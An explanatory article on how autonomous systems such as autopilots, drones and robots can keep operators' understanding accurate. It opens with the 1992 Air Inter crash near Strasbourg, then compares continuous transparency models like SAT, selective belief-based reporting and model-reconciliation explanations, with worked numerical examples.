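# How autonomous systems can keep their operators' understanding accurate through short reports and shared intentions

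## Why operators lose track of what an autonomous system is doing

Human–autonomy communication is a branch of human-factors research that studies what information an autonomous system should give its operator, and when. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without step-by-step commands, such as a drone flying a search pattern, a ship's autopilot, or an AI agent (a program built on a language model that works through software tools). The operator supervises the system and is responsible for what it does. Operators rarely watch every step, so they decide when to intervene based on a mental picture of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. If that picture is wrong, they may intervene too late or not at all. Much of the early evidence comes from airline cockpits, where pilots have long supervised capable automation and flight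 recorders preserve what happened second by second.

### The descent near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a wooded mountainside while approaching Strasbourg. Eighty-two of the 90 passengers and five of the six crew died. The main source for events on the flight deck is the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

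The pilots had changed their plan late. The captain wanted the type of approach he knew best on this aircraft, but accepted one with no radio beam to mark the descent path after the controller warned of a delay. He converted the slope printed on the chart into an angle, 3.3 degrees, and briefed it aloud. At approach speed, that angle means losing about 800 feet a minute.

The A320's autopilot could fly such a descent in either of two modes. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set a slope in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and small display window. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to *Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Either setting took 33 clicks of the knob. The Commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly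 in vertical speed mode. It flew the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the rate that the captain's briefing implied.

Just under a minute passed between the start of the descent and the impact. About 20 seconds in, the vertical speed indicator reached the end of its scale, turned amber and stayed amber. Half a minute in, the captain noticed that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes. The co-pilot called out the height at which they should cross the next beacon, then went back to watching the aircraft's sideways alignment with the runway, which had been a problem since the last turn. The captain remarked that they would have to watch the descent. Fifteen seconds later an automatic voice called "two hundred", and a second after that the aircraft hit the trees with the autopilot still engaged.

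The Commission thought the crew believed that the vertical path, which they had left to the autopilot, was standard and under control. How the wrong command was entered remains uncertain. The Commission rated it "quite probable" that the pilots thought they had selected the angle mode, and also "quite probable" that the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode and dialled "33" from memory because that was the figure in his briefing. It rated a fault in the control panel "not very probable" but could not exclude one. Mode confusion is therefore only a likely cause. But under all three explanations, the crew failed to notice for most of a minute that the aircraft was doing something they had not intended.

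The manufacturer intended pilots to check every selection on the primary flight display, the main screen in front of each of them. That screen showed the heading, altitude and speed they had selected but not the selected vertical value, so they could not check the number that mattered there. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the same screen, stayed centred because the aircraft was following its command exactly. A useful message would have given the command with its unit and its consequence: "Descending at 3,300 feet per minute, below the minimum height by nine miles out." A better one would have added that the briefed slope called for 800 feet per minute. But the autopilot did not have that information, because the captain had briefed his co-pilot and the autopilot had only the number in the window.

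The Commission found no evidence of a major intrinsic failure in how the cockpit presented vertical information, and it could not show that the layout caused the error. The window labeled the active mode, though in letters about a third the size of the numerals, and the amber warning was lit for some 40 seconds. The Commission did criticize the displays as too weak to alert a crew that had misunderstood its flight path, although they served a crew that already understood it. Airbus A320s later showed vertical speed with all four digits, "-3300". The French aviation authority also warned operators about confusing the two modes, a step that the Commission approved within a month of the crash, as the FAA's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (2022) records.

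### What the operator has to know

Researchers describe failures of this kind with a handful of terms that overlap in ordinary speech and need keeping apart.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to explain what it has just done and predict what it will do. A driver who thinks that basic cruise control slows the car for bends has a wrong mental model. Good models take time to build. The Air Inter captain had flown about 160 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60. The Commission cited an estimate by the psychologist René Amalberti that pilots need some 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft before they have a clear idea of how much they know about it. Mental models also affect what people notice. A signal that contradicts the model has to be much stronger to be noticed than one that fits it, and the Commission described such models as "sometimes spectacularly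 resistant to discordant signals".

Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Most of the field uses the definition by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) gives the questions that a passenger in a self-driving car might have. Does the car see the pedestrian ahead? Why is it moving to the left? What will it do next? A person can succeed at one level and fail at the one above. The Air Inter captain perceived the rising airspeed but did not understand it. He treated it as a matter of speed alone and used the airbrakes without asking why the aircraft was accelerating, so he had no basis for projecting where the descent would end.

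Partners also need some understanding of each other. They share a mental model when their understandings of the task and the team are compatible enough for each to predict the other. The cognitive engineering group at Georgia Tech includes in this model who can do a given task and who is responsible for making sure it is done correctly. The partners' understandings need not be identical. A surgeon and an anaesthetist know different things, but they can work together well as long as both know who will call a halt if the patient's blood pressure drops. Kaufman and colleagues similarly note that partners may have the same awareness or each hold complementary parts of it. The Air Inter pilots, who had never flown together before that day, had a gap in their shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Both attended to the lateral path, and neither had clearly taken on the vertical one.

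It is doubtful that a machine can be a partner in the same sense. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, treats the human team as only a metaphor because people and software represent the world so differently. An autopilot works from numbers and rules, while a pilot relies on habit, imagery and rough judgement as well as logic. According to the report, the two need some shared understanding of each other's role and intent, but each can otherwise keep its own speciality.

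A system is transparent to the extent that an operator can tell its intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. In Kaufman and colleagues' running example, a fictional taxi ride, the car announces that it is moving to the left lane to prepare for a left turn at the next stoplight. The announcement covers the action, the reason and the next event. The Air Inter autopilot showed its action in a form that was easy to misread, and did not show what the action would lead to.

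Workload, finally, is the mental effort that a task demands, which researchers often measure with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. The Air Inter captain had a high workload in the 24 seconds before he began the descent. He answered a correction from his co-pilot and reset the heading twice, the controller cleared the aircraft for its final approach, and the captain called for more flaps.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

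The Commission drew on the work of the psychologist David Woods, who with Nadine Sarter published the best-known studies of how pilots lose track of automation. Their central idea is the mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on by mistake is a common example. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that each mode added to make automation more flexible gives the operator another way to do the job, but also another thing to understand and track. Designers had added modes faster than they had added ways to help operators follow them.

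Unlike caps lock, which changes only when somebody presses the key, an autopilot can change mode by itself, for instance when it reaches a target altitude or when a protective limit trips. The Air Inter aircraft was close to such a change. At its flap setting, the autopilot would have abandoned the selected vertical speed and reverted to another mode at 204 knots, and the captain saw 192 on his display when he reached for the airbrakes. Sarter and Woods concluded that these automatic changes had made a new kind of mode error possible. Besides doing the wrong thing, operators can now fail to act because they haven't noticed that the system has moved into a mode nobody asked for.

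In an automation surprise, the system does something unexpected, or fails to do something expected, and the operator discovers that they have misunderstood it and has to work out why. In an experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods studied these surprises using a simulated flight full of events designed to reveal what pilots understood about their flight management computer. The pilots could operate the computer in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding showed when something abnormal happened and time was short, which is also when a misunderstanding does the most harm. The problem is therefore hard to see in ordinary operations, where operators with good and poor models of the system behave much alike.

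In the Strasbourg investigation, the Commission used incident reports to estimate that a vertical mode error went unnoticed for some time about once every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies roughly a dozen such cases. In most of them, the crew was surprised and corrected the error. In two similar incidents, the crew was alerted by a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft closes on terrain. Air Inter had not fitted this system to its A320s.

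### What a report costs

An autonomous system could keep its operators better informed by reporting more, but every report takes up some of the attention they hoped to free by handing work to it. The Commission described this trade-off in terms of confidence. An operator who trusts a system assumes that it will behave as expected between checks. With no trust at all, the operator would have to check continuously, which is impossible. Safety suffers when confidence is either high or low, because a highly confident operator checks rarely and may miss the true state of affairs, while one with little confidence checks so often that they have no capacity left for anything else.

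Reports that turn out not to matter do further damage, because operators learn to disregard them. Ground proximity warnings are an example, even though the evidence for them looks strong. According to the FAA, US accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground averaged 2.8 a year before the device became compulsory, and fell to none in most years after 1978. At Strasbourg, the first useful alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. An average crew needs five or six seconds to react and the autopilot another seven to stop the descent, which would have left time to spare.

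Air Inter had not installed the warning device, partly because early trials on its routes had produced many false alarms. The version on the market when the airline made its choice would also have given false alarms on this approach at the speed the crew flew. The Commission considered a crew that had heard two minutes of false warnings on the outbound leg and then heard them again in the turn, and thought it "extremely unlikely" that this crew would have acted on the last, genuine alarm. It thought that a crew with regular training, on an approach laid out to avoid false alarms, would very probably have pulled up. The Commission acknowledged that these were judgements about imaginary flights, but they rest on the sound principle that whether people act on a message depends on the messages they received before it.

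Even accurate messages can become a burden. In the taxi story, the car's spoken explanations fascinate the son but soon give his mother a headache, so she switches them to text. Barnes and colleagues say that each partner must know when to push information to the other and when to ask for it. Deciding when to do each is hard, and researchers disagree about it.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft spends an hour flying to a search area and another hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it stays to monitor the target. Otherwise it flies on to its exit point.

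An operator who knows this plan can predict much of what the aircraft is doing without any report. Forty minutes after the start it should be in transit, and at ninety minutes it should be searching. At two hours the operator cannot tell from the plan alone, because what happens next depends on whether there is a target. The operator can also be wrong earlier, even when nothing has failed. If a headwind delays the arrival by twenty minutes, at minute seventy the operator will assume that the search has begun while the aircraft is still in transit.

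Researchers take three views of what the aircraft should report. Some think it should show its actions, reasons and predictions throughout the flight, as in the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model that Barnes and colleagues describe. Others support selective reporting, in which the aircraft sends a message only when the operator's estimated beliefs differ enough from its own information. A third group would have the operator and aircraft start with a shared intention before take-off, and have the aircraft report when it departs from the plan. A shared intention is a goal and outline plan to which both partners are committed, with each knowing that the other is committed.

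## The case for showing actions, reasons and predictions throughout

Suppose a search-and-rescue drone stops and hovers over one spot for several minutes. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who knows it should be flying back to base will suspect a fault. The drone behaves the same way in both cases, so the operator can't tell just by watching it whether something is wrong. The US Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons used this example in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) to argue that a robot should keep its operator informed of its goal and progress.

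Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and their colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed much of the case for continuous transparency. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wrote in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) that a person "could not intervene effectively" without knowing an agent's plan, its reasoning and the state it expects to reach. Cha, Barnes and Chen add in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (2019) that US military doctrine makes human operators responsible for what such systems do. Operators who are responsible for a decision need some way to check it before they see the results.

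Operators need to see the reasoning as well as the plan because they often know things that the system does not. In another of Lyons's examples, a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who hears that the ground sensors are compromised can steer the robot manually, but only if they know that it relies on those sensors. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a planning agent that lists the three constraints behind its plan. The operator has read an intelligence report that makes one of them unimportant, and tells the agent to ignore that constraint. In both cases the system has no information that anything is wrong, so it does not raise an alarm. The operator can catch the mistaken premise only if the system shows its reasoning even when nothing seems wrong.

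The Army researchers Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) argued in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* that operators should trust a system less once they learn that it is unreliable, so the researchers do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case. Operators need to accept the system's suggestions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. A transparent interface should make three mistakes rarer: rejecting a good suggestion, accepting a bad one, and replacing a bad one with something equally bad.

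### The three levels of the SAT model

The 2014 report introduced the SAT model, which sorts what an interface should show into three levels. A phone navigation app can illustrate them.

| Level | What the interface shows | In a navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Turn left onto Mill Road" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considered | "Accident on your usual route" |
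| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty | "Arriving at 5:40, give or take five minutes" |

Real navigation apps tend to give an arrival time without a margin of error. As Cha and colleagues point out, the estimate depends on assumptions about traffic and speed, and the driver usually cannot see how far wrong it might be.

The levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and projecting. Chen and colleagues also drew on a method of building software agents from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and on human-factors researcher John Lee's advice to show operators a system's purpose, process and performance in simplified form.

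The levels of the SAT model describe what an interface should reveal about the agent, whereas Endsley's describe what a person needs to know about the whole situation. Endsley's levels also build on one another, while a designer can leave out one of the SAT levels. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator under time pressure, who may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

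The original model places uncertainty in level 3, but the same group later separated it in some experiments and labeled it "U". Uncertainty is hard to display well because people misjudge probabilities, especially those near 0 or 1. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it increases the odds about fivefold, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. The 2014 report suggests using ranges or graphics instead of probabilities alone, and training operators to interpret them. For military displays, it recommends stating the chance of success, because people take greater risks when the same odds are presented as a possible loss. Chen and colleagues admit that the research on the best format is "anything but clear". Words may convey uncertainty without a number. Cha and colleagues give the example of telling the operator that the condition of the road near the east gate is unknown.

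### Two-way communication and Lyons's model

In the 2014 model, information about the plan went from the agent to the operator. The 2018 paper by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues introduced the Dynamic SAT model, which added communication from the operator to the agent. It also described how the three levels affect one another. In their example, an autonomous vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign, but gets stuck in mud on the way to the sign. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it switches to the goal of getting out, which brings new constraints and predictions. If a display updated only the goal, the operator would still see the reason and prediction from the old plan.

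In the extended model, the operator can correct the agent at any of the three levels by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or supplying information that alters the forecast. The agent needs this input because it cannot find the best plan without information about the operator's intent, constraints and overall objective. The Air Inter autopilot lacked this kind of information.

In a 2018 proposal, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also hoped that two-way communication would prevent overload by letting operators specify what they need. They reviewed experiments that had mainly varied what the agent showed the operator, and they left the effect of what the operator tells the agent to future work. Two-way communication also requires an agent that can learn from human input, or at least interpret it.

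The extension borrows from Lyons, whose model covered the human side from the beginning. He divides transparency into six parts, which he also calls models. Four concern the robot and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the general rules it follows with people, including when it might override an order.
- The task model covers its current step, its goals and progress, its capabilities and any errors.
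- The analytical model covers the principles it uses to make decisions.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

The other two models concern the operator. A teamwork model shows which tasks belong to the operator and which to the robot, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model shows what the robot has detected about the operator's workload, emotions or fatigue. For example, a robot that detected overload might recommend that it take on more of the work.

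The SAT model is organized around a plan, covering what the agent will do, why, and with what result. Lyons organizes his model by subject, with no separate heading for prediction. Some of his subjects, such as the robot's purpose, hardly change during a mission, so he treats training as a second way to provide transparency, alongside the display. If operators learn the robot's purpose and decision principles beforehand, its reports can be shorter.

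Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, also warn that irrelevant or excessive information can leave users more uncertain than before. They suggest that explaining intent may matter most when a military robot departs from the original plan. The three SAT levels do not give departures this priority.

### Fitting the levels onto a display

Chen and colleagues expected operators' workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen. To limit this, they suggested that the system do the difficult calculations, such as the chance of success, and that related information be combined in a single graphic. Two US defense projects tried to apply the SAT levels for operators with very different amounts of time.

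The Autonomous Squad Member is a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Soldiers who might come under fire can spare only a glance at its screen. An early version used green, yellow and red panels to show the robot's condition and expected losses, with colored rings on a map marking hazards and helpful terrain. A later version replaced much of this with a compact group of icons. One icon shows what the robot is doing, another shows the main reason (such as saving time) and a third shows the predicted effect on its resources. Squares beside a battery symbol show how much energy the action will use and how uncertain that prediction is, without any text. A solid square means the robot will certainly lose one level of energy, and a faint square beside it means it may lose another.

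Cha and colleagues note that the icons show a soldier the robot's main motive but not how the robot weighed it against others, and they suggest making this information available on request. A later experimental version added a second set of icons under the first to show the logic behind the robot's goal, reasoning and prediction. This layering keeps the first look short, although that version displayed the second set without the soldier having to ask.

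The other project, IMPACT, was a planning system for defending a coastal military base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. When the operator chose a "play", a template for a common maneuver, the software worked out which vehicles to send. In a simplified version built for experiments, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative. Participants had two minutes to decide, so the screen could show much more information than the squad robot's.

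In its revised form, this screen had three sections:

- Two maps showed the vehicles in each plan. Larger icons meant faster vehicles, a number gave the time each needed to reach its goal, and a faded icon meant that its capabilities or timing were uncertain.
- A chart compared the plans on time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. A higher circle meant a better result, and a hollow one an uncertain result. The most important factor came first and had the widest column, so the operator could see what the agent had given most weight.
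- A block of text explained the reasoning and predictions, along with any assumption that the agent had made to deal with an unknown.

An earlier version showed the weight of each factor in pie charts placed one above the other, so participants had to compare the plans piece by piece. The new chart put both plans on the same scales. It also placed each uncertain result level with the yellow text that explained it, so operators could look straight across from the symbol to the reason.

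These displays stay on the screen without interrupting anyone, so continuous transparency demands less of operators than a stream of messages would. But an icon can hold too much information. The 2014 report describes one that combined five levels of evidence about trust and risk. Chen and colleagues thought that users would struggle to remember all the combinations and might confuse two that differed in a single detail. Experiments with the squad robot and IMPACT gave mixed results, especially on whether showing uncertainty helps.

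### Adjusting the length of a narrative

Words don't require people to learn unfamiliar symbols, but they usually take longer to absorb. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) therefore proposed a way to adjust a robot's account to its recipient. The work used a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University that accompanies visitors to meetings and carries objects between offices. Its programmers wanted detailed accounts of entire journeys, while office workers might care only about what happened near their own rooms.

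Their method, verbalization, describes a route in English according to three settings. Abstraction controls the vocabulary, which runs from map coordinates at the most concrete level, through angles, distances and times, then simple left and right turns, to named places such as corridors and kitchens. Locality determines whether the description covers the whole route, a building or floor, or the area around one landmark. Specificity sets the amount of detail, from an overview of the journey, through a summary of each floor, to a narrative of every stretch.

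The program first picks the vocabulary and labels the route with place names. It then discards whatever falls outside the chosen area and divides the rest into segments. Finally, it fills in a template sentence for each segment and joins the sentences. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a journey from a third-floor office to one on the seventh floor. The detailed narrative has seven segments: the first office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor and the second office. The general picture treats the whole journey as one segment and gives little more than its start, finish and total distance or time.

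All three settings concern where the robot went or will go. They do not supply reasons, although Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. In SAT terms, the narratives mostly stay at level 1. Others have since applied robot narration to more complicated work. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, by Zhu, Perera and colleagues, extended it to a humanoid robot performing kitchen tasks. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) introduced RONAR, which uses a language model to announce a robot's behavior, analyze its failures and help people fix them.

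### One report at three lengths

The uncrewed aircraft from the earlier example shows what each SAT level adds to a situation report. It is now minute 45, and the headwind will delay the start of the search from minute 60 to about minute 80. Each report below consists of the text in its own row plus the text in all the rows above it.

| Version | Text added | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | "In transit to search area, just over halfway. Will search for target on arrival." | 14 |
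| Levels 1+2 | "Headwind is slowing progress. Holding normal airspeed to save fuel for the full search." | 28 |
| Levels 1+2+3 with uncertainty | "Expected arrival: minute 80, twenty minutes late. Search should end at minute 140. Wind ahead is uncertain: arrival could fall between minutes 75 and 90." | 53 |

With level 1 alone, the operator can confirm that the aircraft is on the right task and decide whether to let it continue. An attentive operator might also notice that it should be three-quarters of the way there by now. But they could not tell whether wind, engine trouble or a detour had caused the delay, and each of those calls for a different response.

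The next 14 words give the cause and the aircraft's choice, which the operator can now overrule. If an early start matters more than a full hour of searching, they can order a higher speed and accept having less fuel for the search.

With the level 3 information, the operator will not assume at minute 70 that the search has begun. They can warn anyone who is waiting for results, or send another aircraft. The range matters when a deadline falls inside it. Suppose a rescue team needs the search to start by minute 85. Given only the single estimate of minute 80, the operator would expect the search to start in time. The range shows that it may start too late, so the operator has reason to arrange a backup now.

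Chen and colleagues suggest that the operator could do without the reasoning when time is short. Leaving it out would cut the report to 39 words. The full version takes about twenty seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking pace. That is acceptable once in a quiet cockpit or control room, but the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller objects that operators often have the least attention to spare for explanations during a mission. An operator who had already seen the wind readings and worked out the delay would also learn almost nothing from it.

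## The case for reporting only what the operator does not already believe

On the selective view, a message is useful only if it changes what the operator believes and the new belief could change what they do. If an operator has already worked out the aircraft's delay from a weather display, the full report won't change what they do, so sending it is a mistake. Reporting "on schedule" is not useful to an operator who already believes it. Reporting "two minutes late" corrects a belief, but it isn't useful if the delay affects no one's plans. The SAT levels sort information by kind, so they don't show whether this operator needs it now.

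The waste grows with the number of vehicles. If twenty drones each send a twenty-second report every five minutes, the operator receives four reports a minute and needs eighty seconds to hear them. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a tension between explaining drones' decisions in detail and leaving the supervisor free to follow the mission. It lists information overload and wrong mental models among the design problems for people who supervise several drones. Explaining more, the obvious way to correct a wrong mental model, adds to the overload. Selective reporting tries to correct only the wrong beliefs.

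Reporting only what the operator does not already believe also makes silence informative. An operator who knows that the aircraft reports any change of more than five minutes can infer from an hour without messages that the schedule still holds to within five minutes. With a continuous display, they would have to check the screen to know this. They still need a way to tell whether the aircraft has nothing to report or the radio has failed, such as a small light that stays on while the link works.

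Many systems filter their messages by importance. The drone software in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) always displays alerts marked as essential. The rest have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only while the screen stays under a maximum. An operator who already knows that a battery is low still gets the alert, because the ranking doesn't depend on what they know. To leave out what the operator already believes, the software needs to estimate those beliefs.

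### A running estimate of the operator's beliefs

Swaminathan, Ren and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2025) built a framework around such an estimate in *Use of Simulated Mental Models and Real-time Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*. It is for a swarm of robots whose operator cannot watch all of them. The software keeps two accounts of the mission. The system plan records where the robots are and what they will do next. The simulated human mental model, or operator model, records what the operator probably thinks. Both can include positions, waypoints and objectives, but the software decides whether to send a message by comparing only their mission times, meaning the time already spent plus the estimated time remaining.

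The process runs as follows:

1. Before launch, the software takes the average mission time from earlier simulations and enters it in the operator model as the operator's initial belief. Low, medium and high thresholds are also in place by then, and the operator chooses how to measure deviation.
2. At each time step, the robots send their positions and the software recalculates the mission time in the system plan.
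3. The software calculates the deviation between the two mission times.
4. If the deviation exceeds the threshold, the software sends the operator a message that compares what they probably believed with the current plan.
5. The software then updates the operator model, on the assumption that the operator now believes the message.

A separate algorithm revises the robots' routes when an obstacle blocks them, and the revised plan goes into the next comparison. Swaminathan and colleagues report that revising the routes is at least ten times faster than planning from scratch, so the system plan can stay current while the robots move.

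In step 5, the software compares the mission time in the system's plan with the one in the operator model. If they differ by more than the threshold, it adds the difference to the operator model, which makes the operator's assumed belief equal to the plan. Otherwise it changes nothing. Swaminathan and colleagues call this a deterministic Bayesian update, but it involves no probabilities.

The uncrewed aircraft from the earlier example now faces a milder headwind. The operator expects it to reach the search area at minute 60, and the threshold is five minutes. The aircraft re-estimates its arrival time every ten minutes. The last column shows the case in which the operator never saw the first message.

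| Minute | Aircraft's estimate | Operator model | Gap | Message? | Real gap if the operator missed the first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 10 | 62 | 60 | 2 | No | 2 |
| 20 | 64 | 60 | 4 | No | 4 |
| 30 | 66 | 60 | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| 40 | 69 | 66 | 3 | No | 9 |
| 50 | 72 | 66 | 6 | Yes | 12 |

The estimate changes five times, but the aircraft sends only two messages. An operator who reads both is never wrong by more than six minutes, and each message corrects the error.

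In the last column, the operator is on the radio at minute 30 and misses the message. The software has already updated its model of the operator's expected arrival time to minute 66. At minute 40 it calculates a gap of three minutes and sends nothing, although the operator still expects the aircraft at minute 60, which is nine minutes too early. In this run, the second message corrects the operator's expectation. If the wind had eased at minute 40 and the estimate had settled at 69, the software would have sent no further message, and the operator would have learned of the delay only when the aircraft did not arrive as expected.

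The update rule assumes that the operator reads and believes every message. A designer could make the software wait for an acknowledgement before it changes the operator model, but people press "OK" on things they haven't read, and acknowledgements add the kind of small task that selective reporting is supposed to remove. The model can also omit things the operator does know. In the opening example, the operator learned about the headwind from another screen, and the framework would have had no record of it. The framework assumes that machines can estimate such beliefs well enough, but whether they can is an empirical question.

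### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The table compares only the latest pair of numbers. Swaminathan and colleagues offer five ways to measure deviation over the whole series of time steps, and the choice matters more than it might seem. With the same estimates and a threshold of five, the first message goes out at a different time under each of these three:

- The sum of all the gaps so far reaches six at the third estimate, so the message goes out when the aircraft expects to arrive at minute 64.
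- The root mean square error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. It first passes five at the estimate of 69.
- The mean gap grows more slowly because the early, accurate readings hold it down. It first passes five at the estimate of 72, when the operator is already twelve minutes wrong.

A fourth measure divides the mean gap by the average mission time in the operator model so that designers can compare long missions with short ones, but it has the same lag. The sum has the opposite fault, because a steady error of one minute, which nobody would care about, accumulates enough to trigger a message by the sixth reading.

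The fifth measure, the correlation between the two series, doesn't suit the purpose because it shows only whether they rise and fall together. If the operator's expected times are always exactly ten minutes too early, the correlation is 1 and the measure shows no problem. In the example above, the correlation is undefined until the first message because the operator's assumed belief stays constant at 60.

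A threshold on the size of the gap also ignores whether the belief matters, which was half of the original argument. Suppose the rescue team needs the search to start by minute 85. The operator believes it will start at 83, and the aircraft's estimate slips to 86. The gap is only three minutes, so the aircraft sends no message, although the operator would order a backup if they knew. On a mission with no deadline, a slip from 60 to 66 triggers a message that nobody can use. It would be better to send a message when the corrected belief would change the operator's decision, but then the software needs a model of the operator's decisions as well as their beliefs. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that preset thresholds need a lot of tuning for each mission and may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. They propose thresholds that adapt to the observed disparity, and a combined score whose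 weights the operator can set.

Swaminathan and colleagues also write that the framework improves situation awareness and reduces the load on the operator, but their results don't yet support either claim. They ran simulated missions to two destinations and plotted the operator model jumping to match the system plan at each message. No person took part. The "operator" was a model that the software updates, so the update rule guarantees the match. They plan a user study that would compare their method with a system that reports every slight deviation, using standard tests of situation awareness and the NASA-TLX.

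### Correcting the belief that makes a plan look wrong

An arrival time is one number, but when an operator is puzzled by a decision, such as why the aircraft took the longer route, the wrong belief may be hard to find among everything they think about the mission. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed a way to find it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They objected that planning software usually justified its plans in a "soliloquy", using only its own model of the task. That may help an expert who is debugging the software, but an operator judges the plan by a different model. If the plan looks wrong to the operator, the explanation should correct only the differences responsible.

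The formal version needs a little notation. A planning model consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, with the requirements, effects and cost of each. Call the system's model R and the operator's version of it H. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, which counts as infinite if the plan would fail there, and Cmin(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The system has chosen a plan that is the best available in its own model:

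C(π, R) = Cmin(R)

The operator sees a cheaper alternative:

C(π, H) > Cmin(H)

The plan and the two models together make up a model reconciliation problem. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns H into an updated model, H′, in which the plan looks closer to the best:

C(π, H′) − Cmin(H′) < C(π, H) − Cmin(H)

Each correction must change a detail of H to match R, so the system may not invent facts. The explanation is complete if the plan π is the best one in the operator's updated model H′, that is, if C(π, H′) = Cmin(H′).

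Suppose the aircraft can reach the search area along the coast or inland. The operator thinks the coastal route takes 25 minutes and the inland route 30, so when the aircraft goes inland, it seems to be wasting five minutes. But the aircraft has data on a headwind that adds ten minutes to the coastal route. Reporting the headwind is enough to explain the plan, because it raises the operator's estimate for the coastal route to 35 minutes and makes the inland route the better choice.

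The operator might not know two more facts. A naval exercise would delay the aircraft by ten minutes on the coastal route, and a detour around restricted airspace would add eight minutes to the inland route. The true times are then 45 minutes along the coast and 38 minutes inland, so inland is still the right choice.

| What the operator has learned | Coast | Inland | Does inland look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
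| Nothing yet | 25 | 30 | No |
| Headwind | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| Headwind and detour | 35 | 38 | No |
| Headwind and naval exercise | 45 | 30 | Yes |
| All three | 45 | 38 | Yes |

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look best. Here the headwind alone is enough, and so is the naval exercise alone, since each adds ten minutes. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that minimal explanations are often not unique, and that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. An operator with a weather display might prefer the headwind because they can check it.

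The third row shows the weakness of a minimally complete explanation. If the operator later hears about the detour from someone else, the inland route looks wrong again, although everything they have learned is true. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that still holds after any further true correction. Here it consists of the headwind and the naval exercise, which together make the inland route look best whether or not the operator hears about the detour. It can never be shorter than the minimally complete explanation, and is often longer.

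Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the same problem with Fetch, a wheeled robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches, lowering its torso, before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. An operator who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the step. But if they later learn that the robot must also crouch, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look faulty. The monotonic explanation instead gives two other facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one.

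Both kinds of explanation can succeed completely in the formal sense and still leave the operator wrong about what will happen next. After hearing about the headwind, the operator accepts the inland route and expects it to take 30 minutes, but it will take 38. Adding the naval exercise makes the explanation stronger but doesn't correct the estimate, because the detour doesn't affect which route is better. The Georgia Tech framework would correct the eight-minute error but would not explain why the aircraft went inland, so this operator needs both methods.

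### What the method assumes

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software starts from the operator's model and tries corrections, first one at a time and then in combination, until the plan is the best one in the corrected model. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this search on standard planning problems after deleting details at random from the simulated operator's model. With ten deletions in problems about stacking blocks or steering a rover, the explanation needed only one to three corrections. In delivery problems with five deletions, it needed four or five because nearly every deleted detail affected the plan.

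The search can also be slow. In one block-stacking problem it took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten, which is too long for an aircraft that has to explain a turn. Chakraborti and colleagues tried a rougher search that doesn't guarantee completeness, but it saved much time only in the delivery problems.

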